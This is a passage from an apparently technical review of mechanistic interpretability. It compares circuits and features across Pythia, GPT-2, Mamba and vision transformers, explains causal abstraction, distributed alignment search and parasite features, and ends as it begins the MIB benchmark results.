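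- **Same features:** both networks represent the same properties, such as a name having occurred twice.
- **Same circuit:** both networks use the same kinds of components, connected in the same way. Matching heads by number would be pointless, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary.
- **Same mechanism:** both networks carry out the same computation, whichever parts they use.

Clock and pizza networks both place numbers on circles but combine them differently, so finding the same features in two networks does not show that they use the same mechanism. The 75 copying circuits from Pythia seemed to do the same thing even though their edges differed, so circuits can share a mechanism without being identical.

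### Indirect objects across the Pythia models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked the Pythia models on four simple tasks throughout training, including the indirect-object task that researchers had analysed in GPT-2 small. They measured performance in models with up to 12 billion parameters. In models with up to 2.8 billion, they also used EAP-IG to look for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance at each checkpoint.

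The study of GPT-2 small covered only one trained model, but these measurements provide evidence of emergence during training. Name mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, during or just before the rise in performance. The score was a difference between two logits, so the objection about metrics is weak. The model with 70 million parameters lacked the ability, the one with 160 million had it, and larger models reached about the same score.

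The heads that did the work changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance did not fall. To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, the team worked out the circuit at the end of training and then went back through the checkpoints, calculating for each step

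share explained = (effect of ablating the expected heads) / (effect of ablating all heads that could influence the step).

If cutting off the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers lowers the logit difference by 1.4, and cutting off every earlier head's influence on them lowers it by 2.0, the S-inhibition heads account for 70% of the total effect. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these shares were generally above 50% and stayed level once the circuit had formed. The shares were above 70% for the heads that write directly to the output.

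This is good evidence that the broad algorithm persists when the heads that carry it out change. It is weaker evidence that nothing else changes, because up to half of a step could come from heads that nobody has classified. The team also reselected the heads at each checkpoint based on their behaviour, and at the earliest step it accepted any head with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score. Larger models' circuits used more components, and the 160-million-parameter model, unlike the others, had no duplicate-token heads.

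Copy suppression heads have opposite effects on this task in GPT-2 and Pythia. These heads make a word less likely if it appeared earlier in the text and the model is already about to predict it. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, they lower the logit of the correct name. In Pythia they help, because both names are strong candidates by the time these heads act, and the heads push down the one that occurs more often, which is the wrong answer.

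Whether the two families share a mechanism therefore depends on the level of description, as it did for the clock and the pizza. At a high level, both detect the repeated name and favour the other one. But predicting the effect of removing the copy suppression heads requires knowing which family the model belongs to.

### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

Tigges and colleagues had to describe the algorithm before they could look for it elsewhere. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test called congruity that skips the description. If two models share a mechanism, a variant of one should be no easier to recognise as its relative than the other model is. The test works as follows:

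1. Take two models and identify the components that do not belong to each one's circuit for the task.
2. Change or remove some of those components to make variants of each model. These should still use the original mechanism.
3. Run the models and variants on the same inputs and record their internal activations.
4. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into another.
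5. For each model, check whether its activations are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of the other model. Score 1 if they are and 0 if not.
6. Repeat n times, add the scores for both models to get s, and calculate congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the models share a mechanism, each check is like a coin toss, so s/n and congruity should both be about 1. If every model is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. Ten rounds give 20 checks, so if a model is closer to its own variant in 14 of them, s/n is 1.4 and congruity is 0.6.

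Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on a task with known answers, in which a model decides whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built them into transformers. They generated 100 variants of each, with different weights and architectures. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm and low otherwise. Different sorting algorithms had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another but 0.01 with the counting algorithms, so the score may also reflect how closely two algorithms are related.

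For the indirect-object task, they compared Pythia and GPT-2 models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, using ten variants of each model and 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the differences Tigges and colleagues had found by hand. If the result holds up, researchers could analyse Pythia-160M and apply their findings to Pythia-2.8B, which would save a lot of work.

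The test requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so mistakes in earlier circuit searches can affect its results. Pythia and GPT-2 also differ in training data and design, and low congruity might reflect those differences instead of the mechanism. A useful control would be a task that both families solve in the same way, such as copying a repeated sequence. If congruity between the families were still 0.13 there, the score would be weak evidence about how they handle indirect objects. Sun and Toneva also report unexpectedly high congruity between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium, and between Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small, and don't know why.

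The formula can also give a perfect congruity score to two models that are easy to tell apart. If one model's variants all resemble it closely while the other's vary widely, the first model may always be closer to its own variant and the second never, which makes s/n equal to 1. Intermediate scores are hard to interpret too. Sun and Toneva got 0.48 for tokens of all kinds when they compared GPT-2's ordinary next-token prediction with its ability to name parts of speech, but this doesn't mean that the model predicts text by partly identifying parts of speech.

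### Induction without attention heads

All these models are transformers. Mamba, a language-model architecture from 2023, has no attention heads, so it is a harder test of universality. A transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. Mamba keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it at each token. Leaving out some details, the state h and the output y at position t are

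hₜ = Aₜ ∘ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ + Dxₜ,

where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Aₜ controls how much of the old state to keep, Bₜ what to write into it and Cₜ what to read out, and all three depend on the input xₜ. Before this step, a short convolution blends each position with the few before it. Information can therefore move between positions through the convolution or through the state.

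Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, traced induction in a 24-layer Mamba model with 130 million parameters. Path patching still worked, but they had to patch states and convolution inputs instead of heads. In the sequence A B C D A, where the next token should be B, patching the state just before the second A had the largest effect in layer 17. Within that layer, the important input arrived at C, one position after B, where the convolution had combined information about A and B.

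| Step | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Link B to the A before it | A previous-token head, at B | The convolution, at the token after B |
| Store the pair | In the residual stream at B | In the state of layer 17 |
| Retrieve B at the second A | An induction head attends to B | Layer 17 reads it from the state |

Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that both architectures implement the same induction algorithm. The steps correspond, though the team compared them only qualitatively. Patching shows the route the information takes, but not how the state keeps the pair A B separate from the other pairs it has stored. A transformer keeps them separate by matching queries with keys. The delay of one position is also unexplained, because Mamba could in principle write the pair into its state at B.

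### Indirect objects in Mamba

The same delay appeared in a larger Mamba model, with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested the model on sentences that name three people and then have two of them give something to the third. The model had to supply the third person's name, and did so correctly about 96% of the time.

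They wanted to know which layers move information between tokens. To block this movement in a layer, they fed its convolution activations from a corrupted prompt, which also corrupts what reaches the state. They blocked every layer and then restored them one at a time, always choosing the layer that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Every resulting set included layers 39 and 15, and layer 39 always came first. Other ablations also pointed to layer 39, whose convolution passes each name on to the next position.

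In the most convincing experiment, the team replaced one name with another by averaging the input to layer 39's state for each name, then subtracting the first name's average and adding the second's. The output changed to the intended name more than 95% of the time. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they worked much less well at the fourth and fifth, where a name appears for the second time. The convolution covers too few tokens to distinguish a first mention from a second, so some earlier layer must already have marked the repetition.

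That is what we would expect if Mamba, like GPT-2, detects the repeated names and rules them out. But nobody has shown that it does the second step, and the layers before and after 39 remain largely unexplained. The tools transferred to Mamba better than the explanation of GPT-2 did, since both ACDC and edge attribution patching found sparse circuits, made of whole layers and parts of layers instead of heads. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also cite other teams that successfully used probes on Mamba, edited facts stored in it, and steered its output by adding vectors to its activations.

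The problem of rival circuits also appeared in Mamba-2. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied heads in this model (groups of state channels, not attention heads) that respond strongly to boundary tokens such as line breaks. Removing these heads reduced success at finding a planted item in a text of 1,024 tokens from 30 out of 30 to 0 out of 30. But removing a nearly separate set of highly active heads had an equal or larger effect. A probe that picks out the first set therefore finds important heads, but not the only ones that could be called the circuit. In the original Mamba, however, where Jiang and Zhang examined single channels, the channels that the probe picked out were responsible for the effect.

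### Matching features between architectures

Features are easier to compare across architectures than circuits are, because an SAE can be trained on any model's activations. Wang, Ge and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of Pythia-160M and the smaller Mamba model, which share a tokenizer and training data. They ran a million tokens through both and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature with the most closely correlated activity. They repeated the comparison with a second Pythia model trained from a different random seed, and with a second set of SAEs for the original Pythia model.

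| Pythia-160M features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba features | 0.74 |
| Features of Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Features from new SAEs on the same model | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture made little more difference than changing the random seed. Matching features also tended to lie at the same relative depth in each model. The team found almost no similarity when they compared neurons instead of features. The results for RWKV, another recurrent architecture, also supported their conclusion.

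The average correlation makes features look more universal than they are. Matches with a correlation close to 1 were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix, and we might expect any two models with the same tokenizer to have those. More complex features typically correlated at 0.3 to 0.8. Mamba also has twice as many layers as Pythia, and so twice as many SAE features to choose the best match from. The experiment is still fairly strong evidence that the two models share simple features, but it can't show that they use those features in the same way.

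### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each as a token. Replacement models, which Anthropic used to trace the Dallas prompt, become unwieldy because an image has hundreds of patches. Kim, Kim and colleagues simplified the method in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025). They trained SAEs on the residual stream at each layer and linked features in neighbouring layers without tracing the attention between patches. They also averaged each feature over the whole image and corrected the gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers.

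They tested the circuits on 1,500 images with three vision transformers. The table gives their average faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes.

| Units in the circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Features did much better than neurons. This does not contradict what Arora and colleagues found in Llama, since their neurons came from inside the MLP blocks, while these circuits run through the residual stream. The circuits were highly faithful, but the links between their features were less well supported. When Kim and colleagues removed a circuit's features in one layer, the activity of its features in later layers fell by about 54% on average, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits.

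The second layer of the ViT contained curve detectors that together cover every angle, like those that researchers had earlier found in convolutional image networks. Other features responded to positions in the image, much as some units in language models respond to positions in a text. The architecture also affected the features. One corner detector responded to a corner within a single patch but not to the same corner split between patches. These results are evidence of shared features, but the method is poorly suited to showing that two networks share a mechanism that depends on location, because averaging over patches discards where things are in the image.

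### Newer kinds of language model

Barez and colleagues list transferability beyond transformers among the field's open problems, and the problem differs across several newer designs. In a mixture-of-experts model, the terms "neuron" and "attention head" keep their usual meanings, and the neuron study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B used such a model. But a router chooses which sub-blocks process each token. Patching an activation can change that choice, so a circuit would have to include the router.

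Hybrid models combine attention layers with layers like Mamba's. They could perform induction in either kind of layer or divide the steps between them, and researchers can't tell which from the existing studies of pure transformers and pure Mamba models. Diffusion language models fill in many positions at once over repeated passes. Path patching usually starts from the logits at the last position and works backwards, so researchers would have to decide which position and which pass to start from. Whether the circuits for copying and identifying indirect objects have counterparts in these designs is still unknown.

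### What it takes for a finding to generalise

These studies use "the same" in several senses. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which a finding about one model might hold in another:

| Kind of match | What the models have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job |
| Developmental | The components form at a similar point in training |
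| Positional | The components are in the same layer or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | The components interact with other parts in the same way |
| Configurational | The components correspond to similar regions or shapes in weight or activation space |

Trott tested two of these on heads that attend to the previous token, which support induction. He used nine random seeds for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. At 16 checkpoints, he measured the average share of each head's attention that went to the previous token. In all four sizes, strong previous-token attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Correlations between the developmental curves averaged 0.99 across seeds of the same size and 0.95 across sizes. Larger models developed the behaviour slightly earlier and more strongly.

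The heads' positions in the network were much less consistent. Among the 14-million-parameter models, for example, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Claims about when these heads form are therefore safer to extend to a new model than claims about where they form. The study measured only which tokens the heads attend to, so it does not show that they have the same function in each model.

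Trott argues against the objection that only a functional match matters. He agrees that it is the minimum, but thinks further matches make it more likely that two circuits really are the same. A stronger objection is that automated tools may soon find the circuits in any new model, so researchers would not need to generalise from old ones. Trott replies that they would still need a way to describe how all those circuits resemble one another. That seems right, although automation would make it less harmful to be wrong about universality.

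Trott's account does not yet predict which models will share a mechanism. Such a prediction would need to identify what causes the match, such as training data, architecture or size, and these are hard to separate in the available models. The Pythia models share their data and architecture, so either could explain their agreement, and GPT-2 differs from them in both. Trott also points out that developers release models for their own research or commercial reasons, so the public ones are not a representative sample.

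Very little of the evidence comes from large models. Trott's largest model had 410 million parameters, and the Mamba models in the induction and indirect-object studies had 130 million and 370 million. Tigges and colleagues traced circuits only in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, leaving out the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models because they required too much compute. The two omitted models learned the indirect-object task more slowly than the mid-sized ones, so a different mechanism would be least surprising there. Tigges and colleagues also expect that harder tasks, which small models cannot do, may allow a wider range of algorithms.

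Researchers can study a small model in place of a large one only if the small model has the ability in question, and by definition it lacks abilities that emerge with scale. It might still contain some of the parts of such an ability. Researchers could look for those parts in the small model, but they would need the larger one to find out how the parts fit together.

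## Causal abstraction: a common definition of a correct explanation

To compare mechanisms across models, researchers first need a way to decide whether an algorithm describes a single network. Checking the network's answers isn't enough, because different algorithms can give the same answers. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose a stricter definition, under which an algorithm correctly describes a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same result as changing the matching part of the network. They hope this definition can serve as a common language for the field's methods.

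### Matching interventions

The definition treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a function for each variable, called its mechanism, that computes its value from the other variables. In a network, the variables are activations, and the weights determine the mechanisms. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value.

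An alignment connects the two models. It gives each variable in the algorithm its own group of activations, along with a map that translates those activations into a value of the variable. The groups cannot overlap, and some activations may belong to none of them. If τ is the translation of the network's whole state, the algorithm is a correct abstraction of the network when

τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

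for every intervention i on the network that has a counterpart ω(i) in the algorithm.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. The researcher takes a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). S is 3 for the base and 9 for the source, so replacing S in the base calculation with its source value gives 9 + 3 = 12. If a group of activations holds S, then copying those activations from the source run into the base run, which is called an interchange intervention, should change the network's output from 6 to 12.

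One successful swap proves little. Each number in this source is 3 higher than its counterpart in the base, so copying the sum of any two gives 12. A source with uneven differences can tell the possibilities apart:

| What the copied activations hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| b + c | 12 | 17 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 20 |
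| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the base and source are always the same input, this is just how often the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

The accuracy needs a baseline. One of Geiger and colleagues' examples is a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm has two middle variables, which record whether each pair matches. With three equally common shapes, a pair matches a third of the time, so the base and source agree on a given middle variable in (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9 of cases. In those cases, swapping the variable doesn't change the algorithm's output, so copying neurons that have no effect on the network's output would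 score about 56%.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to run this algorithm. They used code to confirm that the network and algorithm matched on every swap, including all 531,441 combinations in which the two middle variables come from separate source inputs. An exhaustive check like this is impossible for a language model. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out, work on large models aims in practice for approximate abstraction. The researcher has to choose how to measure the similarity of two results, which interventions to sample, and how to combine the scores. KL divergence and logit differences both fit this scheme, so it can express most of the faithfulness scores in the earlier cases.

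### Distributed alignment search

In a trained network, a variable may share its neurons with other variables. Suppose two neurons store the numbers x₁ and x₂ along axes tilted by 20° from the neurons' own axes. If both numbers are 0 in the base, and the source has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, copying only the first neuron gives x₁ = 0.88 and x₂ = −0.32 instead of 1 and 0. Copying the component along the x₁ axis gives the right values.

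For a subspace with k directions uᵢ, of length one and at right angles to each other, the swap is

new activation = base + Σ uᵢ (uᵢ · (source − base)).

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and other colleagues introduced in 2023, learns these directions:

1. Choose a variable in the algorithm, a place in the network where it might be, and a number of directions k.
2. Take a base and a source input, and calculate the algorithm's output after swapping the variable.
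3. Swap the current subspace in the network, and adjust its directions by gradient descent so that this output becomes more likely.
4. After many pairs, measure the interchange-intervention accuracy on new ones.

DAS doesn't change the network's weights. A variant called boundless DAS also learns the size of the subspace. In a network trained on the shapes task, the algorithm wasn't visible in the weights, but DAS found a rotation of the activations under which the algorithm fitted the network.

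Results in large models can be much worse. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan et al., 2026) applied DAS to Llama 3.1 8B using RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about entities such as cities. The goal was to find a subspace that holds a city's language but not its country, continent or time zone. Copying this subspace from Tokyo to Paris, for example, should change the language to Japanese but leave Paris in France. A version of DAS that trains for both requirements at once reached only 14.3% accuracy on new examples.

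### Older methods in the same terms

Geiger and colleagues restate many existing methods as tests of particular causal models. This shows what each method can establish, without changing any results.

| Method | Restatement | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | An interchange intervention | A predicted output for each patch, where patching alone gives only the size of an effect |
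| Path patching | Interchange interventions nested inside one another | An exact statement of which components to freeze and which to recompute |
| Mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through chosen neurons | A chain from input to middle variable to output | A condition for complete mediation, which is that no effect bypasses the neurons |
| Ablation and circuit analysis | An input, an output, and a switch for whether the ablation is on | A reminder that the model has no variable for the concept, so the test can't show how the network uses it |

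Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, looks more like a test of an algorithm. It replaces activations throughout the network with activations from other inputs. The replacement comes from a random input where the hypothesis treats a connection as irrelevant, and from an input with the same value of a variable where the hypothesis says the activations hold that variable. For the base (1, 2, 3), the activations that supposedly hold S could come from (2, 1, 9), where S is also 3. If the hypothesis is right, the output should still be 6. The score is the share of performance that the network keeps.

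But causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose the inputs. It doesn't change S in the algorithm and check that the network's output changes to match. Geiger and colleagues therefore model causal scrubbing with the same switch as circuit analysis. Scrubbing can show that the proposed information is enough to preserve the behaviour, while an interchange intervention also tests what happens when that information changes.

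Causal abstraction treats sparse features as new coordinates for the activations. This makes the choice between neurons and features a hypothesis to test, without assuming in advance that every feature is a direction. Geiger and colleagues require the change of coordinates to be reversible, and they require interventions on separate features to give the same result in any order. A sparse autoencoder meets the first condition only approximately, because it does not reconstruct activations exactly. Overlapping features, as in superposition, can violate the second, because setting one feature also changes the measured values of the features it overlaps with.

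Steering usually adds a fixed vector to an activation, so the result still depends on the activation's original value. Because this modifies a mechanism without replacing it, steering requires a broader idea of intervention. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to cover such changes. A steering result can then support a claim about an algorithm if researchers name the variable it should change and predict the effect.

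By these standards, the swap from Texas to California in Claude 3.5 Haiku was close to an interchange intervention. It had a source prompt, a named variable and a predicted answer, "Sacramento". But the researchers could choose how strongly to activate the California features, whereas an interchange intervention copies the values from the source run.

### Swaps that work for the wrong reason

A swap can succeed by a route that the network does not normally use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, discuss an early version of this objection, which Makelov and colleagues published under the name "interpretability illusion". It can happen with an activation of just two numbers. Suppose the first is 1 or −1 depending on the category of the input, but no later part of the network reads it. The second controls the output but is 0 on all real inputs. Swapping either number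 alone does nothing. Swapping along the diagonal between them has a different effect:

- base activation: (−1, 0)
- source activation: (1, 0)
- activation after the swap: (0, 1)

The two activations differ by (2, 0), and the component of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this component to the base activates the dormant second number. The output now changes with the source's category, although the network never uses the category. DAS looks for directions that change the output in the predicted way, so it could find this diagonal.

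Makelov and colleagues considered such directions unfaithful because they rely on part of the activation that has no effect on the output. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including Geiger, replied that this isn't necessarily a fault. A network might store a variable along the diagonal, as (1, 1) or (−1, −1), while later parts read only the second number. The diagonal would then be the right direction even though the first number has no effect. This is a convincing objection to the criterion, but it doesn't make the original example faithful. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by checking whether real inputs ever activate the second number.

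The choice of alignment map is a more general problem. In 2025, Sutter and three of the same colleagues proved that any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be an arbitrary reversible function. Different inputs generally produce different activations in a transformer, so a sufficiently flexible map, like a flexible probe, can perform the computation itself, whether or not the network does.

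Restricting the maps to rotations or other linear functions gives only partial protection, as *Parasite Features* shows. Such maps would also miss variables that some networks appear to represent nonlinearly.

### Parasite features

A parasite feature combines two directions that the network uses for unrelated purposes, or of which it doesn't use one for the task. The discriminative direction separates the inputs into two groups, and the steering direction changes the output. A linear map can link them, so that a swap moves the activation along the steering direction whenever the base and source belong to different groups.

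Sutter and colleagues prove that this is always possible if the groups are compact enough. Suppose the groups lie beyond δ and −δ on the discriminative direction, and the output changes beyond t and −t on the steering direction. A suitable invertible linear map exists if

gap / spread > (m + t) / 2δ.

Here, the spread is the width of the wider group along the discriminative direction, m is the largest size of any real activation along the steering direction, and the gap is the shortest distance from a real activation to a steering threshold. With δ = 1, t = 2, m = 1 and a gap of 1, the groups are at least 2 apart, and the condition holds if each group is less than 0.67 wide. The condition does not require the network to connect the two directions. The team proved a similar result for rotations under stricter assumptions.

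They then looked for an absurd feature in Pythia-1B. Under their made-up rule, masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, so "The woman next to the counter" should continue with "are". The model does not follow this rule, but when they allowed a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, swapping the "gender" feature strongly changed the odds of singular and plural verbs. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

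The same method found a more plausible feature, the carry in two-digit addition. For example, 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so copying the carry variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of such sums right, but earlier work using rotations had failed to find a carry variable in it. Adding the linear map made the swaps work.

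To see why they worked, the team moved prompts to points throughout the plane that the map had found. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but moving prompts along it did not change the answer. Moving them along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10. In the real number-agreement task, by contrast, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

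Removing the carry plane reduced accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. This is a very small loss for a variable that many sums supposedly need, although the team acknowledges that self-repair could have hidden some of the damage. The team could also make the carry control changes in the answer by amounts other than 10, which counts against the feature because no sensible method of addition would do this.

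Llama may still compute a carry and store it nonlinearly. The result is also compatible with the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which need no carry variable, but it isn't evidence that Llama uses them. It shows that a false explanation can have high interchange-intervention accuracy. Sun and Toneva likewise treat a successful alignment as necessary but not sufficient, which is one reason their congruity test doesn't specify an algorithm. This problem is separate from a task having several valid circuits or algorithms, because an alignment with no rival could still be parasitic.

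### Sorting inputs by where the algorithm fits

An accuracy such as 78% could mean that an algorithm is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li and colleagues, whose co-authors also include Geiger, developed a method to distinguish these cases:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment, for example with DAS.
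3. Link two inputs if swaps in both directions match the algorithm, and look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, and find out what the groups have in common.

They first tried this on a version of GPT-2 small trained to compute (A and B) or C. DAS found an early position in the network that seemed to hold the final answer, with an accuracy of about 78%. In one group of inputs, "A and B" was always false, so the answer was C. In the other, "A and B" was always true, so the answer was true whatever C was. The position apparently held C rather than the answer.

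The accuracy fits this interpretation. If A, B and C are each true half the time, "A and B" is true a quarter of the time. Swapping C gives a different result from swapping the whole answer only if C is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "A and B". This has probability 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16, so a position that held C perfectly would score 81%.

Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the algorithm as a separate variable, repeated the procedure, and found that the variable's parts were A and B. They concluded that the network did not use the equivalent formula (A or C) and (B or C).

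In Gemma 2 2B, the method showed where a hypothesis about how the model answers questions about a list holds. Each prompt described what ten people did, then asked about one of them. Under the hypothesis, the model finds the position of the relevant person and retrieves the answer from there. Swaps matched this hypothesis when the person was among the first three or last in the list, but often didn't when the person was in between. A classifier using sparse features could pick out new prompts on which the swaps matched the hypothesis 98% of the time. This is good evidence for the hypothesis on those prompts, because under it many of the swaps should move the answer from one position to another.

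For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 14.3% overall but about 98% within groups made up almost entirely of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. These high scores don't show that the subspace represents English or Spanish, because a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the language unchanged, and a subspace with no effect would pass that test. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace doesn't represent language in general.

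Sorting the inputs can therefore improve an algorithm or show where it stops working, but each group still needs its own baseline. The method also starts by removing the inputs the model gets wrong. The published indirect-object circuits failed to reproduce those mistakes, so a high score after sorting would not reveal that kind of failure.

### Which claims should generalise

Even a faithful alignment covers only the inputs and interventions researchers tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many interpretability results fail to generalise because researchers draw stronger conclusions than their evidence supports. They apply the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal claim to the example of a model refusing harmful requests.

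| Level | Question about refusal | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations predict refusal? | Someone can read refusal from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, which the model answered, what change would have made it refuse? | The change would have worked for this one run |

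None of these results establishes that the activations are *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new kinds of attack. Ablating a circuit shows that its components affect behaviour on the tested prompts, but the claim that the circuit is a key cause of the behaviour is stronger than that.

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the exact quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow, and the explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. The source (4, 5, 6) is a simple example of the last, since it could not distinguish a + b from b + c. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in a set of texts, no method can determine from those texts alone which of the two a feature represents. A claim about sentiment then might not hold for texts where the two change independently.

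Joshi and colleagues also describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about a fully specified activation edit on one prompt, because researchers can rerun the network with that edit. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and change every activation exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. It is harder to show that the edited activation represents the concept in the claim, and *Parasite Features* is good evidence that a successful edit doesn't show this.

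### A definition for finished networks

Causal abstraction makes disagreements about "the same algorithm" more precise. The right level of detail for the algorithm still depends on the purpose, as it did for the clock and the pizza. Once researchers have chosen that level, they can test whether a network fits the description. They also have to report the alignment, the permitted maps and the sampled inputs, since changing any of these can change the result.

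Causal abstraction does not explain how a mechanism formed. It compares an algorithm with a network whose weights are already fixed, without referring to training data, the loss or earlier checkpoints. If two training runs ended with identical weights, the same explanations would count as correct for both networks, even if one had learned the task gradually and the other had grokked it.

Researchers could use interchange-intervention accuracy as a progress measure by computing it at successive checkpoints to see when an algorithm starts to fit, but someone would have to work out the algorithm first. The objection about metrics would also apply, because the score counts each output as either right or wrong. An alignment subspace learned on the final checkpoint may not suit earlier ones, but refitting it at every checkpoint gives DAS repeated chances to find a parasite feature.

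Even a reliable curve would show only when the mechanism formed, not why. Explaining why would require a causal model of training, with variables such as the frequency of examples, the amount of weight decay and the strength of each partly formed component. Researchers could then intervene on those variables and check the predicted effect on the mechanism, as Olsson and colleagues did when they changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form.

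## Shared benchmarks and evaluation criteria

Causal abstraction defines when an algorithm fits a network, but most interpretability papers report other measures. As Barez and colleagues point out, researchers judge sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error and sparsity, circuits by how much of a behaviour they recover, and steering vectors by how much they change the output, although people use all three to steer models.

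Scores for dictionaries, circuits and steering vectors can't be converted into one another. Suppose a single direction in the residual stream carries everything a model needs for some task but accounts for only 1% of the variation in its activations. Missing this direction raises a dictionary's reconstruction error by just one percentage point, but a model running on the reconstructed activations can't do the task. A circuit of whole attention heads might recover the behaviour completely without revealing that direction. A steering vector might produce the same behaviour along a different direction that the model never uses on its own.

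### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) aims to make methods comparable by fixing the tasks, the models and the altered prompts used for patching. The benchmark has two tracks. In the circuit track, a method has to find the components and connections that matter most for a task. In the causal variable track, the method starts from a proposed algorithm and has to find where the network stores one of the algorithm's variables.

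| Task | What the model has to do | Variables to find |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Name the person who receives something | Identity and position of the subject |
| Arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | The carry in addition |
| Multiple choice | Pick the colour that the prompt has just stated | Position of the right option; its letter |
| ARC | Answer school science questions with four options | The same two, on the easy questions only |
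| RAVEL (variable track only) | State a fact about a city | Country, continent and language |

The benchmark uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The team also trained a fifth model to solve the indirect-object task with a circuit they had specified, so they know which edges are correct, but only for this model. Anyone can submit a method, and the final scores come from private test questions.

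The circuit track uses the recovery formula, with 0 for a fully ablated model and 1 for the full one. Since larger circuits usually recover more, Mueller and colleagues measure recovery f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and combine the results in two ways:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

where k is the share of edges kept. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well. CMD, the circuit–model distance, rewards circuits that behave like the model, including any parts that make it worse, and a perfect score is 0. If f were about 2 at nearly every size, CPR would be about 2, which is excellent, and CMD would be about 1, which is worse than choosing edges at random.

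Both integrals give most of their weight to large circuits. Circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges account for only a tenth of the score, though researchers usually hope to find circuits much smaller than that. The effect of this weighting is visible in random circuits, which have a CMD of around 0.7 in every model. A method would score 0.75 if its circuits recovered nothing until they included more than half the edges.

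### Which methods did best

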